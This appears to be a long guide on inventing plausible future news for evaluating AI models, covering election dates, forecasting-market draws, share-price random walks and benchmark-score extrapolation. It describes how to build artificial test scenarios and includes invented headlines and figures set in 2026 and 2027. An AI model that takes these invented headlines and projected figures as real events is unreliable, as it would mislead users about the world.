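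Polls are the only guide to the outcome. Le Pen polled between 29.5% and 34% for the first round, and November's run-off polls had her beating Philippe by about 55% to 45% and taking more than 65% against Mélenchon. Linternaute's *Sondages de 2e tour de la présidentielle* warns that voters find such match-ups very abstract before the campaign is under way, and that supporters of defeated candidates often decide late. She is the favourite, but an author should not treat her victory as a fixed point.

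Here are two invented headlines for 19 April 2027, the day after the first round:

> Le Pen and Mélenchon Reach French Run-Off
>
> Le Pen Elected President in First Round With 38% of Vote

The first headline is sound. It invents an outcome and assumes that Le Pen is eligible, but two candidates go through, and both were leading in December. The second breaks a rule, because in France a candidate with 38% goes to a run-off. The figure is only slightly above Le Pen's best polls, and the equivalent headline would be unremarkable in Mexico, where the candidate with the most votes wins in a single round. A model could reject the story based on the French constitution alone, without any information about 2027.

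### What a tournament draw rules out

A sports tournament is similarly structured, but its participants and procedure become clear in stages. By late November 2025, the dates of the 2026 men's football World Cup (11 June to 19 July) and the stadium for the final, near New York, were public. The draw, which assigns teams to groups and so determines their possible routes to the final, was due the following week.

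FIFA, football's world governing body, had already announced that it would place Spain and Argentina, the two highest-ranked teams, in opposite halves of the draw, and do the same with France and England, ranked third and fourth. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that if all four won their groups, no two of them could meet before the semi-finals.

An author inventing the summer's results in November 2025 could already rule out some matches. If Spain and Argentina both won their groups, they could meet only in the final or the match for third place. Spain could meet either France or England in a semi-final, depending on the draw. After the draw, two of the six possible pairings among these four teams could occur in a semi-final, and the other four only in the final or the match for third place.

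All of this depends on the teams winning their groups. If Spain had finished second, it would have followed another route and might have met Argentina earlier. An invented quarter-final between them therefore needs an invented group stage in which at least one came second. Each invented result limits which matches can follow, so a set of stories about one tournament needs a single record of scores and standings. Similarly, the first round of the French election determines who runs in the second.

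Six World Cup places were still undecided after the draw, all of them in the lowest group of seeds, according to England Football (2025). Play-offs in March 2026 would fill them, and Italy was among the teams involved, as Premier League's *Where and when does the FIFA World Cup 2026 draw take place?* shows. In January 2026 an author could safely write that Spain was preparing for the World Cup, but writing the same of Italy would have meant inventing the result of the play-offs.

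### Product launches and their names

Companies seldom publish launch dates years ahead, but many launch products in the same season each year. From 2012 to 2025, Apple announced new iPhones every September except in 2020, when it did so in October. An article in which Apple presents new phones in September 2027 is therefore well supported, even though Apple has not announced a date.

The name is much harder to predict. From 2007 to 2024, Apple released one main version of the iPhone's operating system each year and numbered them from 1 to 18 without a gap. Every year the number fitted the formula

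version = year − 2006.

For 2025 the formula gives iOS 19, but Apple called that year's version iOS 26, after the year ahead. The formula had matched all 18 previous versions, so anyone who used them to estimate its likely error would have estimated zero.

A wrong name does not necessarily spoil a test. A model whose training data ended in 2024 would have predicted iOS 19 as the next version, so it would probably have rated an invented review of iOS 19 as more believable than a genuine review of iOS 26. An author who knows about such a change can explain it in the article, as much of the real coverage did in June 2025. If Apple keeps the new system, the version released in September 2027 will be iOS 28, but after the jump from 18 to 26, an author has good reason to be less sure of that than if the sequence had been unbroken.

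Some names follow no pattern. Journalists often called Apple's first folding phone the iPhone Fold before Apple named it the iPhone Duo. In 2025 Anthropic's main models were Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and nobody outside the company could have deduced that a later one would be called Claude Fable.

A report of a product launch can hardly leave out the product's name, which is usually in the headline. But an author can put the launch in the background of another story. An article about a chip supplier's profits or Christmas shopping can mention demand for "the latest iPhones". Real journalists often use such phrases, which stay correct whatever Apple calls the phones.

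### How often schedules fail

The best figures are for parliamentary elections. Schleiter and Tavits's *The Electoral Benefits of Opportunistic Election Timing* classifies 318 elections in 27 European countries between 1945 and June 2013. It counts 186 as regular and 132, or about 42%, as early. Of the early elections, 44 were held early because the government saw an advantage in it, and 88 because the government had failed or was about to, for instance by losing a coalition partner.

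Schleiter and Tavits counted elections as "regular" if they took place up to 60 days before the end of the term, and also included some that returned to a country's customary month after an earlier disruption. The share of elections that an author could have dated to the exact day several years ahead must therefore be lower than 58%.

The risk varies greatly between countries because constitutions differ in who can dissolve parliament. Schleiter and Tavits scored this power from 0 to 10. Norway scored 0, since nobody there can call an early election, while British prime ministers scored 10 until 2011. Sweden allows early elections, but they do not start a new term, so the next regular election still takes place on schedule. The scheduled date of a Norwegian or Swedish election is therefore more reliable than that of a Danish one, which the prime minister has complete discretion to call early.

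An election date fixed by an ordinary law is less reliable than one fixed by a constitution. In 2011 Britain passed an act that took away the prime minister's power to choose the date. Under the act, the next election after 2015 was due in May 2020. Britain instead held elections in June 2017 and December 2019, and parliament repealed the act in 2022.

Presidential elections tend to keep to their schedule more reliably. French voters have directly elected their president 11 times since 1965, and only two of those elections were early, one in 1969 after Charles de Gaulle resigned and one in 1974 after Georges Pompidou died in office.

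These figures allow a rough estimate of how confidence should fall with distance. Suppose that a parliament lasts four years and that the risk of an early election is the same at every moment. If 58% of parliaments reach a regular election, the chance that an election *t* years away will take place on schedule is

P(on schedule) = 0.585^(*t*/4).

For the French presidency, two early departures in about 68 years give a risk of roughly 3% a year.

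| Time until the election is due | European parliament, on average | French presidency |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 94% | 99% |
| 1 year | 87% | 97% |
| 2 years | 76% | 94% |
| 4 years | 58% | 89% |

The French column depends on only two events, so its risk estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. The parliamentary column is probably too optimistic about the last year or two of a term. Schleiter and Tavits discuss the political scientist Alastair Smith's argument that a popular government does best to use most of its term and call an election at the last favourable moment. Margaret Thatcher did roughly this in Britain in 1983 and 1987, when she called elections about a year before she had to. But the risk falls sharply once a government has formally called the vote.

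Sports organisers postpone events less often. Of the 33 Summer Olympics due between 1896 and 2024, organisers cancelled three because of the world wars and postponed one, the Tokyo Games, because of the Covid-19 pandemic, so 12% did not take place on schedule. The postponement came only four months before the opening ceremony, and the Games took place in summer 2021, still called Tokyo 2020. The European football championship also moved to 2021 and kept its name. Like other upsets, postponements tend to come in groups because a single cause can disrupt many events, so the rest of the invented news should reflect that cause.

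Organisers can also change a date long in advance. FIFA awarded the 2022 World Cup to Qatar in 2010, and for more than four years the obvious guess for the final was July. In 2015 FIFA set it for 18 December to avoid the summer heat.

Product launches have no comparable base rate, and individual delays show only that launch dates can slip, not how often they do. CD Projekt, a Polish games studio, planned to release *Cyberpunk 2077* in April 2020, then moved it to September and later to November. In early October the studio announced that the game was ready for manufacture. Three weeks later it delayed the release again, to 10 December.

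Parliamentary elections are more often early than late, because a term has a legal end, while product launches and sports tournaments are more often late. An author can make a story about a launch safer by dating it a few months after the planned release. This does not work for a story about an election campaign, because the vote may already have happened.

A later postponement does not invalidate a test that an evaluator runs before the event, because the model cannot have information about the change. Postponements matter more for articles that evaluators want to reuse.

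The precision of an invented date should therefore depend on how far away it is and who can move it. For the French election, less than five months away, an author can use the exact Sunday. For the one after that, "April 2032" is reasonable, though there is around a 15% chance that a president leaves early and the date changes. For a parliamentary election three years away in a country where the prime minister can call one at will, even the year is doubtful, so an article is safer mentioning only that the parties are preparing for the next vote. An American presidential election is an exception, because federal law fixes the day and a vacancy does not bring the vote forward. An author can use 7 November 2028 with nearly as much confidence now as in the month before the vote.

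## Using unresolved forecasting questions

An author writing about a scheduled election knows its date but has to choose a winner. Forecasting sites, where people estimate the chances of future events, can help with that choice. On Metaculus, forecasters enter probabilities and score points for accuracy. On Polymarket, they trade contracts for real money. A "Yes" contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 41 cents suggests that traders see about a 41% chance.

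A question on one of these sites gives the author an exactly worded event, a deadline, a current probability and resolution criteria, which are the rules for deciding the answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* (2026), a call for entries on a popular blog, shows how much the wording matters. Its example of a weak question is "Will 2027 be especially hot?" A better question is whether NASA's GISTEMP temperature data will rank 2027 as the warmest year on record. A "Yes" to the second question gives an author most of a news story, far more than a "Yes" to the first would.

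### From a question to a headline

Polymarket has an open question on who will win the next French presidential election. According to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket, the question covers the next election whether it takes place on schedule or early, and includes any second round. If nobody knows the result by the end of 31 December 2027, New York time, the answer is "Other". That deadline is almost eight months after the planned run-off, so the author still has to take the election date from the official calendar.

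The table gives a headline for each way the question could resolve. The prices come from Macro Markets, a betting site that copies them from Polymarket, as shown on 5 December 2026. The last headline is dated 1 January 2028, and the others are dated 3 May 2027, the day after the run-off.

| Resolution | Price | Invented headline |
|---|---|---|
| Marine Le Pen | 41% | Le Pen Elected President of France |
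| David Lisnard | 32.5% | Mayor of Cannes Wins French Presidency |
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon | 14.5% | Mélenchon Elected President of France |
| François Hollande | 5% | Hollande Returns to Élysée After Ten Years |
| One of 43 other named people | 8.9% in total | Philippe Elected President of France |
| Other | not shown | France Ends 2027 With No Presidential Result |

The question covers only the winner, so the margin has to come from the polls. An early November poll had Le Pen beating Mélenchon 68% to 32%, according to The Rio Times' *Le Pen Leads Every Runoff in New French Poll* (2026). An article in which she takes about two-thirds of the vote against him would therefore have some support.

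Polymarket lists a separate yes-or-no contract for each possible winner of the election. A "Yes" for Lisnard is enough for a headline, but a "No" leaves 46 other named people who might have won, so it is better to treat the whole election as one question with many answers.

### Drawing the outcomes

The author first collects the questions and records all their probabilities on the same day, because prices can move quickly. Le Pen stood at 48% and Lisnard at 27% on 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Marine Le Pen's Odds Jump to 48% in France Election Market* (2026). A day later they were at 41% and 32.5%. Combining Le Pen's price from the first day with everyone else's from the second would bring the top four to 100% and leave nothing for the other 43.

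Even on a single day, the prices rarely add up to exactly 100%. The 47 prices on 5 December came to 101.9%, so the author has to rescale them by dividing each one by the total:

probability of a candidate = candidate's price / sum of all prices.

This gives Le Pen 40.2%, Lisnard 31.9%, Mélenchon 14.2%, Hollande 4.9% and everyone else 8.7%. An author should check the smallest prices separately before drawing. Emmanuel Macron, for example, was at 0.25% and should be removed because he can't stand again.

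The second step is to draw an outcome at random, weighted by the probabilities. The author can have a computer generate a random number between 0 and 1. Le Pen wins if the number is below 0.402, Lisnard if it is between 0.402 and 0.721, and Mélenchon if it is between 0.721 and 0.864. If the number is 0.58, Lisnard becomes president in this invented future, and every later story has to be consistent with that.

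Some questions need a second draw for the date of the event. If the question is whether two governments will sign a treaty by 30 June and the first draw gives "Yes", the signing could fall on any day up to the deadline. An author who always used the deadline itself would have implausibly many treaties signed on the last day of a month.

### When one outcome depends on another

The third step is to check the outcomes against each other, since separate draws can produce impossible combinations. On 18 November, Polymarket had one market on who would win the French presidency and another on who would reach the run-off. Lisnard was at 17.2% to win and 22.6% to reach the run-off, according to The Rio Times' *France Poll Puts Le Pen, Mélenchon in Runoff* (2026). If an author drew the two answers separately, Lisnard would win the election without reaching the run-off in

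0.172 × (1 − 0.226) = 0.133,

or about 13% of futures. That could happen in reality only if he won more than half the vote in the first round, and he was polling at 12% or less.

The same calculation gives 5% for Le Pen and 6% for Mélenchon, so about a quarter of the invented futures would contain this error for one of the three. The author can avoid the error by drawing the winner first and then choosing a losing finalist from the remaining candidates. If Lisnard wins, the natural opponent is Le Pen, who had an 89.5% chance of reaching the run-off.

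Other combinations are possible but much too common when an author draws them separately. Suppose a candidate has a 0.4 chance of winning the presidency, and a parliamentary election follows a month later. The candidate's party has a 0.6 chance of winning parliament if the candidate won, but only 0.15 if the candidate lost. The party's overall chance is

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.33.

The probability of both victories is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If an author drew the two results separately, using 0.4 and 0.33, it would be only 0.4 × 0.33 = 0.132.

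| Result | Correct probability | If drawn separately |
|---|---|---|
| Wins presidency and parliament | 0.24 | 0.132 |
| Wins presidency only | 0.16 | 0.268 |
| Wins parliament only | 0.09 | 0.198 |
| Wins neither | 0.51 | 0.402 |

Drawing the presidential and parliamentary results separately would produce divided government in 47% of futures instead of 25%. A reader might accept any one of these stories, but a large set would contain far too many divided governments. To get the right mix, the author draws the presidential result first, then uses a probability of 0.6 or 0.15 for parliament depending on that result.

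Forecasting sites usually publish overall probabilities like 0.4 and 0.33, not the conditional probabilities behind them, like 0.6 and 0.15. A writer who has only the published pair can't tell where the chance of both victories falls between 0 and 0.33. Prediction markets have been slow to offer questions about how likely one event is if another happens, known as conditional questions. One reason, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, is that the site must refund everybody when the condition isn't met.

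An author could ask an AI system for the missing figures, but this is one of the weaker uses of AI forecasting. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested models in about late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten reports that by November 2026 experts at the institute expected some improvement, but still thought the best human forecasters were ahead.

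There is at least a simple check on a model's answers. If *a* is the party's chance after a presidential win and *b* its chance after a loss, they have to satisfy

0.4*a* + 0.6*b* = 0.33.

If a model's probabilities were 0.7 and 0.2, they would imply an overall chance of 0.40, so at least one of them would have to be lower.

The last step is to write the stories, and the author has to consider what the tested model's training data covers. A Lisnard victory was a reasonable outcome to draw in December 2026, but the training data of Claude Fable 5.2 ends in June. Most of Lisnard's rise came in the autumn, and in mid-November the pollster Elabe had him up four points in a month. A story about President Lisnard should therefore mention how a mayor overtook better-known rivals, just as one about Le Pen should mention the appeals court.

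### Always choosing the favourite, or the drama

Drawing lots allows for upsets, which an author would exclude by picking the most likely answer to every question. A future without upsets is very unlikely, as the earlier calculation with 100 questions showed. Real questions often have much weaker favourites than the 90% in that example. EconoTimes lists the leading candidate in five countries' leadership markets on 4 December 2026.

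| Office | Favourite | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| President of France | Marine Le Pen | 48% |
| President of the United States, 2028 election | Jon Ossoff | 17% |
| Prime minister of Italy | Giorgia Meloni | 55% |
| Prime minister of Israel | Gadi Eizenkot | 86% |
| President of Argentina | Javier Milei | 49% |

If the five results are independent, the chance that all the favourites win is 1.9%. On average, 2.55 of them will win. Ossoff is the favourite in the American race, but an article that made him president would still have an 83% chance of being wrong.

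An author who wants exciting news may make the opposite mistake and let every favourite lose. The chance of that is 1.4%, even lower than the chance that they all win. So many upsets at once would also need a common cause, such as a financial crisis.

Unlikely events do sometimes happen. In the summer of 2026, forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI solved one that September. An author who always chose the most likely outcome would have missed this, while one who chose outcomes at random according to their forecast probabilities would have included it about one time in 20. Choosing at random therefore improves the overall mix of stories, but it doesn't make any particular surprise likely to appear.

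For a single article, choosing the favourite is often sensible, especially one as strong as Eizenkot. Drawing outcomes at random becomes more useful as the number of stories grows. It also lets an evaluator create several futures for the same date. If a model behaves differently after reading that Le Pen won than after reading that Lisnard did, the political news is affecting its behaviour. If it behaves the same in ten versions of May 2027 but differently in December 2026, the date is a more likely cause.

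### How good the probabilities are

Drawing outcomes at their stated probabilities makes sense only if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that researchers analysed about one million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms and found that forecasts generally matched what happened across 12 subject areas. They also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, so an author should be more careful with questions about major events.

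Forecasters can also disagree about the same event. Good Judgment, a company that sells the predictions of "superforecasters", people with unusually good records, compared their forecasts with Polymarket's prices on decisions by four central banks. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* reports an average Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.135 for the superforecasters and 0.159 for Polymarket. The superforecasters did better on 76% of days. The company had an interest in that result, but even if it is accurate, the gap is too small to make much difference to invented news.

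AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people. In Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). This was a statistical tie, since a gap at least this large would be very common if the two teams were equally good (p = 0.935).

| Contest | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
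|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The choice of bot still matters. A team of all 274 bots finished about 12 points behind the professionals, and the four best individual forecasters were all human. But bots have caught up faster than Metaculus (2026) expected in February, when it projected that AI might overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

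In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion with its own test in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment disagreed in *Not So Fast*, objecting that an AI system that relies on market prices will follow the market even when it overreacts to news. It also cited the large leads of Metaculus's professionals, but those date from 2025 and earlier.

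The objection about market prices is more useful to an author. If a bot has read Polymarket's odds before answering, its agreement with Polymarket is not independent confirmation.

AI forecasting was much worse a few years ago, particularly for events long after a model's training. *Are LLMs Prescient?* presents Daily Oracle, a benchmark of questions that a language model generated from daily news articles and worded as if nobody yet knew the answer. Between January 2020 and December 2024, the average accuracy of eight models fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions, where guessing would score 50%, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on questions with four options.

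For several models, but not all, accuracy fell faster after the knowledge cutoff. GPT-4's accuracy on the four-option questions fell by about 4% a year before its cutoff and by about 19% a year after it. Part of the overall decline came from models increasingly refusing to make predictions, because the researchers counted refusals as wrong answers.

Those models are now old, but training date may still matter. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that tested newer models in 2026, could not rule out that Claude Opus 5 had an advantage because its training ended closer to the events in the questions. A model trained on more recent news can search for further information more effectively. An author who wants odds from an AI system should therefore choose one with a late training cutoff and let it search the web, even if the model under test is older.

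Nearly all of this evidence concerns events a few months away. The questions in the spring 2026 contest, for example, all resolved between January and May of that year, according to Metaculus. The evidence gives much less reason to trust probabilities for news set in 2029.

### Why so many questions resolve "No"

Most yes-or-no forecasting questions resolve "No". Of the resolved questions from five forecasting platforms that the Daily Oracle researchers examined, 61% resolved "No", as did 64% of those that passed a quality check. On Polymarket the share is 73.3%, according to Protos' *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket*.

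An author who draws outcomes at the stated probabilities will get about the right number of "No" answers without further adjustment, so these figures are not a reason to answer "No" more often. The bot in that article's title bet on "No" every time and lost money, probably because the prices already reflected how rarely the events happen.

A "No" does not always mean that nothing changed. At least 46 of the 47 contracts on the French election will resolve "No", yet France will almost certainly have a new president. If ten ordinary questions split evenly between "Yes" and "No", adding this one election would raise the share of "No" from 50% to 89%. And when the question is whether a minister will stay in office until June, "No" is the newsworthy outcome, because it means the minister left.

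But many questions ask whether something new will happen by a deadline, and a "No" to one of these usually means that things stay as they were. FutureSearch found that most of one model's wins came from correctly doubting that events would happen in time. A lack of change seldom gets its own headline, but the author can mention it in the background of another story, for example by describing a minister's visit "as talks on the treaty enter a second year".

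### Events that nobody asked about

Forecasting sites choose questions that interest the public and whose answers are uncertain. The contest for 2027 will have only about 35 questions. A future made entirely from such questions would be full of elections, wars and AI records, with few of the local crimes, business results and bus strikes that fill a real newspaper. The author has to add these everyday stories.

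A question's list of answers can also omit someone who later becomes important. In December 2024, Metaculus' *Who will be elected President of France in 2027?* named eight people. Lisnard, who was the second favourite two years later, was covered only by "Other", which stood at 20%. An author who drew "Other" would have known that the winner was someone unlisted, but would have had to guess the name.

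Writing questions from news reports solves this problem, but the questions then miss events that might have happened and never did. Daily Oracle, whose questions come from newspaper reports, acknowledges this limitation. The method also works only for the past.

AI forecasters offer a partial remedy, because they can estimate the chance of anything an author thinks to ask about. Hanania, in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, describes Metaculus's tool Autocast as able to forecast almost any question. An author could ask it about a strike at a particular port or a merger between two particular banks. But every real year includes events that the author would never have imagined, and Autocast cannot supply those.

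### Recognising the question

The forecasting question may be in a model's training data, and the model may have memorised its wording. Metaculus points out that models cannot have memorised the answers to its open questions, because the answers are not yet known. Nobody seems to have tested whether models recognise a question's wording when an invented article repeats it, but the risk is easy to reduce.

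Exact wording makes a forecasting question useful but can sound odd in a news story. A reporter would probably write "2027 was the hottest year on record, NASA says", without naming the GISTEMP dataset in the first line. An article that gave a deadline of 11:59 p.m. on 31 December for the result of a French election would look even stranger, because that deadline matters only to people who have bet on the result. The author should keep the event and its outcome but write a new sentence.

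Rewording may not be enough if the set of stories follows a published list. A model trained on a contest's 35 questions might detect that 35 articles answer them one by one, even if each is well disguised. Taking questions from several sites and mixing them with scheduled events and ordinary local news would make the pattern harder to detect. Using questions that opened after the model's cutoff would also help, because they cannot have been in its training data.

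## Extrapolating prices and benchmark scores

Ordinary news includes figures such as a closing share price, the latest unemployment rate or a new AI model's score on a test. Forecasting questions cover few of these, so an author has to extrapolate the rest from past values. How well that works depends on the series. A population changes slowly, share prices move almost at random, and test scores usually rise but can't pass 100%.

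### Slow series

The world's population was about 8.2 billion in 2025 and was growing by a little under 1% a year. An article set in 2027 can therefore put it at 8.3 billion, which would still be right if growth halved.

The change in a slow series can be much harder to predict than its level. American employers have nearly 160 million people on their payrolls. That total fell by 6,000 in November 2026 after rising by 144,000 in October, according to RTTNews' *Renewed AI Concerns Contribute To Significant Weakness On Wall Street* (2026). Economists had expected a rise of 88,000, so they got the direction wrong, but their error was only about 0.06% of the total. The unemployment rate fell only from 4.1% to 4.0%.

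An invented report on the American jobs figures for next March can give an unemployment rate near 4% with some confidence, but the monthly change in jobs has to come from a wide range that includes losses. The report should probably revise an earlier month's figure, since real reports usually do. October's 144,000, for example, was a revised figure.

### Share prices as a random walk

Past prices are little help in predicting whether a share index will rise or fall, because traders have already acted on any pattern they can see. They are more useful for estimating how far it might move. The standard simple model is the lognormal random walk:

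S_T = S₀ × exp(*m*T + σ√T × Z).

Here S₀ is the price today, T is the number of years ahead, and S_T is the price at that time. The median drift, *m*, is the yearly growth rate of the median price. The actual price is equally likely to be above or below the median. The volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of the change in the logarithm of the price over a year. Z is drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, so it falls between −1 and 1 about two-thirds of the time. The spread grows with the square root of T rather than T because daily rises and falls partly cancel out.

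The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, closed at 24,187 on 4 December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries*. Suppose the median drift is zero and the volatility is 22% a year, an assumed figure in the usual range for this index. Z has an 80% chance of falling between −1.2816 and 1.2816, so the 80% prediction interval after one year is

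24,187 × exp(±0.22 × 1.2816) ≈ 18,200 to 32,100.

| Time ahead | 80% interval | Chance of landing within 0.5% of 24,187 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trading day | 23,800 to 24,600 | 28% |
| 1 month | 22,300 to 26,200 | 6.3% |
| 6 months | 19,800 to 29,500 | 2.6% |
| 1 year | 18,200 to 32,100 | 1.8% |
| 2 years | 16,200 to 36,000 | 1.3% |

The median is the best single guess, but the index has less than a 2% chance of closing near it after a year. Changing the assumptions does not help much. Share indexes have tended to rise over the long run, and median growth of 8% a year would shift the interval to about 19,700 to 34,600. A volatility of 30% would widen it to about 16,500 to 35,500.

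For a news story, the author can have a computer draw a value of Z at random. A draw of −0.555 puts the index at about 21,407 a year later. The author also needs to check that the date is a trading day. 4 December 2027 is a Saturday, so the story would give the closing price for Friday the 3rd.

Figures from December 2025 allow a small test of the method. The first column below comes from the Los Angeles Times' *More drops for AI stocks drag Wall Street to its worst day* (2025). The second comes from RTTNews, except the oil price, which is from NDTV Profit's *US Stocks Slide On Tech Worries, Weak Payrolls Data*.

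| Series | 17 December 2025 | 4 December 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | 22,693.32 | 24,186.78 | +6.6% |
| S&P 500 | 6,721.43 | 7,297.07 | +8.6% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 47,885.97 | 50,760.79 | +6.0% |
| Brent crude oil, per barrel | $59.68 | about $91 | +52% |
| Yield on 10-year US government bonds | 4.15% | 5.01% | +0.86 points |

With the same assumptions, an author writing in December 2025 would have given the Nasdaq an 80% interval of about 17,200 to 29,900, which contains the actual close. For oil, a volatility of 22% would have given an interval of $45 to $79, which misses the actual price of $91. A more realistic 35% gives $38 to $93, which just includes it. Each series therefore needs its own volatility. The usual estimate is the standard deviation of past daily changes in the logarithm of the price, multiplied by √252, because a year has about 252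 trading days.

Extrapolating the trend in oil prices would have given a worse forecast than assuming no trend. Prices had fallen for most of 2025 because traders expected more than enough supply, as the Los Angeles Times reported. They then rose by half, and *Nasdaq sinks about 4 percent* (2026) links the sustained rise to a war between the United States and Iran. An author could have drawn the $91 price at random, but the draw would not have supplied the war, and an article that mentioned the price without a cause would have puzzled an informed reader.

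### Fat tails

Real prices have fatter tails than the model, so extreme moves are more common than it predicts. A volatility of 22% a year implies a standard deviation of about 1.4% a day. On 16 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the Nasdaq fell by 12.3%, or nearly nine standard deviations. If daily moves followed a normal distribution with that standard deviation, such a fall would be unlikely to happen even once in the lifetime of the universe.

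Large moves also come in bursts. In late November 2026 the Nasdaq was on course for its worst November since 2008 and briefly stood 20% below its record close. An author can reproduce both features by building an invented path from real past changes, taken several weeks at a time, instead of drawing each day's change from a normal distribution.

### Paths that are too smooth

An archive covering a year needs many prices, not just the one that a single article needs. Suppose the author has chosen an index value of 21,407 for December 2027 and fills in the months before it with a steady decline from 24,187. The index would then lose about 0.05% every trading day and 1% every month. No real index falls this steadily. If rises and falls are equally likely, the chance that an index falls on all 21 trading days of even one month is only about one in two million.

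A better way is to simulate a path from random daily changes, then adjust it so that it ends at the chosen level. If the path has *n* days, the adjusted value on day *k* is

simulated value on day *k* + (*k*/*n*) × (target − simulated final value),

with every value a logarithm of the price. This spreads the correction evenly over the year and leaves almost all of the daily roughness.

Share prices were volatile at the end of 2026, even by their usual standards. The Nasdaq rose 8.5%, from 22,833.60 on the morning of 25 November to 24,773.02 at the close on 3 December. It fell 2.4% the next day, a Friday, yet RTTNews reported a gain of 0.2% for the week. A writer who knew only about Friday's fall might well have described a bad week.

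Indexes also have to move together. On 25 November and again on 4 December, the Nasdaq fell about one and a half times as far as the S&P 500, which covers 500 large American companies, and about three times as far as the Dow. Separate random draws would often send them in opposite directions. To link two indexes with correlation ρ, the author draws Z₁ for the first, then uses

Z₂ = ρZ₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × ε

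for the second, where ε is a fresh draw from the same distribution. Take a correlation of 0.9, a volatility of 17% for the S&P 500 and a fresh draw of 0.4. The year in which the Nasdaq ends at 21,407 then has the S&P 500 at about 6,900, down 5%. The link is loose enough that the S&P 500 can also do better in a good year, as it did in 2026.

### Percentages that do not match levels

Market reports usually give a closing level, a change in points and a percentage change, so a reader can check each against the others. Subtracting the point change from the closing level gives the previous close, and dividing the point change by the previous close gives the percentage. The table shows this calculation for four real reports, including NDTV Profit's *US Stock Market Today*.

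| Report on the Nasdaq | Level | Points lost | Previous close | Reported fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDTV Profit, 25 November, 9:37 a.m. | 22,772.49 | 961.04 | 23,733.53 | 4.05% |
| *Nasdaq sinks about 4 percent*, 25 November, 11:28 a.m. | 22,833.60 | 899.93 | 23,733.53 | 3.79% |
| The Straits Times, 4 December, preliminary close | 24,187.18 | 585.84 | 24,773.02 | 2.36% |
| RTTNews, 4 December, final close | 24,186.78 | 586.24 | 24,773.02 | 2.4% |

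Every percentage is correct, and each pair of reports implies the same previous close to the last decimal. The two reports from 4 December disagree slightly on the final level because one used preliminary data. An author who copied a single closing price into every article would therefore make the set slightly more consistent than real news. But the previous close should always match, because it is already settled.

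The likeliest mistake is to divide by the new level. That would have made the fall on 4 December 2.42% instead of 2.36%. Recoveries cause trouble too, since an index that has lost 20% has to gain 25% to get back to where it started. Here is an invented headline for 3 December 2027 whose figures work:

> Nasdaq Drops 1.3% to 21,406.52 as Chip Shares Slide

The article below it would have to report a loss of about 282 points, and any article from the day before would have to report a close of about 21,688.

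### Test scores and the logistic curve

Benchmarks are standard tests that developers use to compare AI models. Unlike a price, the record score on an unchanged benchmark can't fall, and it can't rise above the test's maximum.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions across more than 100 subjects, written by experts for the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reported that the best model scored 8% when the exam launched in January 2025. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

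The score rose 66.2 points in the 22 months between those dates, or about 3 points a month. A straight line through the two results reaches an impossible 110% in November 2027.

A logistic curve is S-shaped. It rises slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *bt*))).

Here *p* is the share of questions answered correctly, *t* is time, *a* sets the starting level and *b* sets how fast the score rises. In this model the odds of a correct answer, *p*/(1 − *p*), grow by a constant factor each year. A score of 8% means odds of 0.087, and 74.2% means odds of 2.88. The odds therefore grew 33-fold in 22 months, or 6.7-fold a year. Another year at that rate would bring them to 19.4, a score of about 95%.

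The scores in between do not clearly favour the logistic curve. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) lists a best score of 41.0%, and Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) gives 48.4% two months later. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* is the source of the 53% for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026.

| Date | Best reported score | Straight line | Logistic curve |
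|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| December 2025 | 41.0% | 41% | 33% |
| February 2026 | 48.4% | 47% | 41% |
| June 2026 | 53% | 59% | 56% |
| November 2026 | 74.2%, with tools | 74% | 74% |
| November 2027 | – | 110% | 95% |

The straight line fitted almost perfectly until February 2026, so an author who chose between the two curves by their past fit could easily have picked the straight line, which later breaks down. The logistic curve is preferable because a score can't exceed 100%.

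### Why two scores prove little

The first and last scores in that table come from different conditions, so part of the rise between them may not come from better models. Claude Fable 5.2 had tools, while the model that scored 8% in 2025 did not. Tools can matter a great deal. After the 8% result, Scale AI looked for questions that a model answered correctly only when it could search the web, and removed those that a search easily solved, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025). The exam had therefore changed too, although Scale AI reported similar scores on both versions.

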